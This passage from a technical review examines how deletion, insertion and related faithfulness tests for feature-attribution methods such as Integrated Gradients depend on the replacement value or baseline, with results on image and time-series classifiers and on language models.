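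Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings over 14,000 explanations of the same network, but the paper argues that this doesn't make insertion the better test. It measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

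Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings because insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values. A method can then score well by restoring whichever pixels return the network to familiar inputs soonest, and this may be much the same task for every replacement. With a vision transformer, insertion rankings varied somewhat more, and deletion rankings were as unstable as before.

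The paper found that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score still produced rankings that changed across ten replacements and twelve methods. Earlier work had proposed this difference as a more consistent measure.

Many replacements also still carry information for the network. For most of them, the ResNet predicted a class with high confidence when given an image consisting only of the replacement values.

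The paper computes a replacement image for each network to ease the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic. An algorithm searches for an image that brings all activations just before the final layer to zero. The algorithm keeps the strength of each frequency at its average over the dataset and changes only the phases, which determine where the patterns appear. This image removed information more effectively than existing replacements and stayed closer to the training data.

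This is an improvement, but it doesn't make the test neutral. The search may not find the best image, and zero activations don't guarantee equal class probabilities, because the final layer adds its own constants. In a linear model, the new replacement would still favour IG with the same image as the baseline. The paper tested it only on images, so how well it works for time series is unknown.

### When the replacement resembles one class

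In time series classification, a replacement can make the test work for one class and not for another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, using four standard datasets, two types of network and five attribution methods. They replaced readings in steps of 2% until they had replaced half the series, once starting with the highest-ranked readings and once with the lowest-ranked. Their score is the average gap between the two curves of predicted probability. It is positive if replacing the highest-ranked readings first lowers the predicted probability more, and zero if the order makes no difference.

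The choice of replacement could reverse the order of the methods. On the Wafer dataset with a ResNet, feature occlusion scored worst of the five (−0.164) when Gaussian noise replaced the readings and best (0.329) when a local average replaced them. IG went from second worst (−0.105) to second best (0.198).

Scores also differed greatly between classes, which the averages don't show. Baer and colleagues adjust for this by subtracting half the difference between the two class scores from the overall average. If both classes have the same number of samples, the result is the lower of the two class scores, since (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 is the smaller of a and b. For IG on the FordA dataset, with an InceptionTime network and zeros as the replacement, the average was 0.173 and the adjusted score was 0.000, so one class must have scored about 0.35 and the other about zero.

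They then replaced readings with constants from −2 to 2. The series are standardised, so 0 is the average value. The table gives the adjusted scores for IG on InceptionTime. The first three datasets have two classes, so their columns show roughly the worse class's score. ElectricDevices has seven classes, and its score uses the average difference over all pairs of classes.

| Replacement | FordA | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
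|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.077 | −0.045 | −0.116 | −0.028 |
| −1 | −0.091 | −0.063 | −0.226 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.041 |

Every row uses the same networks and IG attributions. With a replacement of −1, one class in each two-class dataset gets a negative score, as if IG had ranked the readings backwards. With a replacement of 0.5, the same attributions look slightly better than useless for the lower-scoring class in each dataset.

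Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks associate certain replacement values with a class. Suppose a network distinguishes quiet recordings from vibrating ones. Replacing any part of a quiet recording with zeros leaves it quiet, so the prediction doesn't change and even a perfect attribution scores zero. In a vibrating recording, the same replacement removes the vibration, so a good attribution scores well. Their results on FordB fit this explanation, since one class scored close to zero with all the standard replacements while the other's scores varied widely.

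They didn't test the explanation directly. One could do so by running the network on a series made entirely of the replacement value, as Franz and colleagues did with their baselines in the wing study. If the network confidently predicts one class for that series, low scores for that class are weak evidence about the attributions.

### Known answers that disagree with the score

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) next built artificial series in which they knew which readings were informative. Each series has 150 time steps of noise with one pattern added: a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend. In four datasets, the pattern is twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it lasts 60 steps in class 1 and 30 in class 0.

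They compared two scores. One measures how well the attributions find the time steps that contain the pattern, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. The other is the removal score from their first study, with zeros or noise replacing the removed values. For IG on the InceptionTime network trained on waves of different strength, the first score was 0.645 for the strong wave and 0.256 for the weak one.

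When results were averaged over networks and attribution methods, the attributions found the pattern better in class 1 on seven of the eight datasets. But the removal score was higher for class 0 on six. Within each dataset and class, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a high removal score gave almost no indication of whether an attribution had found the pattern.

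These results don't fit the obvious version of the resemblance explanation. Removing part of a strong or long pattern should make it look like the weak or short one, so removal should do more damage in class 1, but the removal score mostly showed the opposite. A series with no pattern belongs to neither class, and the networks never trained on one, so they might assign it to either. The damage depends on which class the replacement resembles to the network, and a person can't always see that in the data.

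The known answer may also differ from the evidence a network uses. A network could measure the length of a level shift from its two edges, without using the middle. An attribution that marked only the edges would then be right, but it would score poorly because the known answer covers the whole shift. The readings just after a short pattern are also evidence that it is short, but the test treats them as unimportant. This could be one reason class 0 did worse on three of the four datasets in which the pattern's length differs.

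*xaitimesynth* (2026), which presents a software package for generating such data, also acknowledges Jang and colleagues' concern that a network may not use the planted pattern.

### What Sturmfels and colleagues concluded

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) drew a cautious conclusion from its removal tests. One test removed the highest-ranked pixels, and another removed a square around the centre of mass of each attribution map. In the second test, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. This may be because objects tend to be in the middle of a photograph, where the centre of mass of a random map also falls.

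On the first test, the blurred baseline had an advantage when pixels were also removed by blurring. Uniform noise might likewise do better if noise replaced the pixels, and baselines from the training data might do better if parts of other photographs replaced them. The article leaves both experiments to future work. The baselines also need different numbers of samples to converge, so using 500 for each may have been unfair.

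The article's broader concern is that a removal test gives the network images unlike any it trained on. If the output falls, the removed pixels may have been informative, or the network may be reacting to the unfamiliar image. The article adds that IG has a similar problem, because the points along its path aren't real images either. It recommends no single baseline, because each one encodes an assumption about what "missing" means and nobody has a correct explanation to compare the results with.

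### Attempts to get round the replacement

#### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-ranked features from both the training and test data and then training a new network. Because the replacement values appear in the new network's training data, they are no longer out of distribution at test time. If its accuracy drops sharply, the removed features contained information that the remaining ones did not.

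Retraining to compare four baselines at five levels of removal takes 20 runs, or 100 if each is run five times. It also measures the accuracy of a new network, which may rely on different features from the original. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of two highly correlated features, of which the original network uses only the first. An attribution that correctly credits the first would seem poor, because a network retrained without it could use the second and lose almost no accuracy.

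The positions of the removed values can also reveal the answer. If a method always removes the readings that make up a spike, the gap is as wide as the spike, and the new network can learn to recognise the gap.

#### Filling gaps with a generative model

A generative model can fill each gap with realistic values, which keeps the altered input closer to the data. *Back to the Baseline* argues that the model may also restore the information the test was supposed to remove. In its example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the attribution correctly highlights the snow, the test removes it, and the generative model fills the gap around the dog with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. If the test removed the dog instead, the model could replace it with snow.

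In an example from the paper, a random selection of pixels and a structured one also led to nearly the same reconstruction, so they would get similar deletion scores. The same could happen with an irregular heartbeat if the model fills in the missing beats from their neighbours. The method is also slow, since a test with 100 steps on 1,000 inputs requires 100,000 reconstructions for each baseline.

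#### Checking the sizes of the attributions

Infidelity scores depend on the attributions' values, not just their order. One common form replaces random groups of features and compares each change in output with the sum of the group's attributions. The score is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

This doesn't avoid the problem, as the earlier model that multiplies two time steps shows. At the input (2, 3), IG assigns 3 to each step with a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 to the first step and 6 to the second with a baseline of (2, 0). The table lists the squared error averaged over three cases, in which we replace the first step, the second step or both.

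| Attributions | Replaced with (0, 0) | Replaced with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 and 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 8 |

The ranking of the two IG results reverses when the replacement changes. With zeros as the replacement, both score worse than attributions of 4 and 4, which sum to 8 although the output is 6. Attributions that violate completeness can therefore get the best infidelity score.

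Kavak and Wachinger used a related score, the correlation between the summed attributions of random groups of pixels and the drop in output when average colour replaced each group. It was 0.02 for a black baseline, 0.07 for one noise baseline and 0.21 for the average over 16 noise baselines. The last was the highest of any method they tested, but it is still a weak correlation.

#### Controlling how much the test removes

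Some faithfulness scores for language models are computed by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution and setting the embeddings of the other words to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this rewards methods with high average attributions. A method whose attributions average 0.8 will have about eight words in ten kept, compared with three in ten for a method that averages 0.3. The first will usually preserve the output better, even if both rank the words identically.

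To correct for this, they raise each method's attributions to a power that makes the averages equal. For example, squaring 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.81 and 0.25, which lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.53. After this correction, no method was consistently best at preserving the output in their tests on Llama and Mistral models. Every method keeps the same expected number of words, but the missing words still become zero vectors, so the test still uses a zero baseline.

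### What a score can support

Changing the replacement doesn't always change how methods rank. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, scored three methods on the image classifier ConvNeXt by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. The methods included RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and their own method, Ra-NEM.

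| Replacement | RISE | IG | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.429 |
| Zeros | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.466 |
| Blur | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.261 |

The methods rank in the same order in each row, though RISE's lead over IG shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blurring. But this comparison is small, and the methods are quite different. Two baselines for IG may have much closer scores, so changing the replacement could more easily reverse their order.

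Ra-NEM trains a second network to produce rankings that maximise the score, using the same three replacements. Averaged over four classifiers, it scored 0.494, compared with 0.374 for IG. If the score defined a good explanation, there would be no reason to look for a better IG baseline, because one could optimise the ranking directly. But Ra-NEM's values only rank the features, so they can't divide a difference in output among them as IG's attributions do.

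A deletion or insertion score measures how well a ranking of inputs predicts the effect of replacing them in a particular way. This is useful when the same replacement occurs in practice. For example, if a hospital system fills missing readings with the last known value, a test that replaces readings the same way shows which baseline best identifies the readings whose loss would change the prediction.

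A more general comparison tests every baseline with several replacements. A baseline has an advantage under its own replacement, so a high score there is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the baseline also wins with replacements that match none of the candidates, and for each class separately. Even then, the result applies only to that model and those replacements. If zero wins when zeros replace the readings and the mean wins when means do, as in the two-feature model, the scores give no reason to prefer either baseline until someone decides what a missing reading should be.
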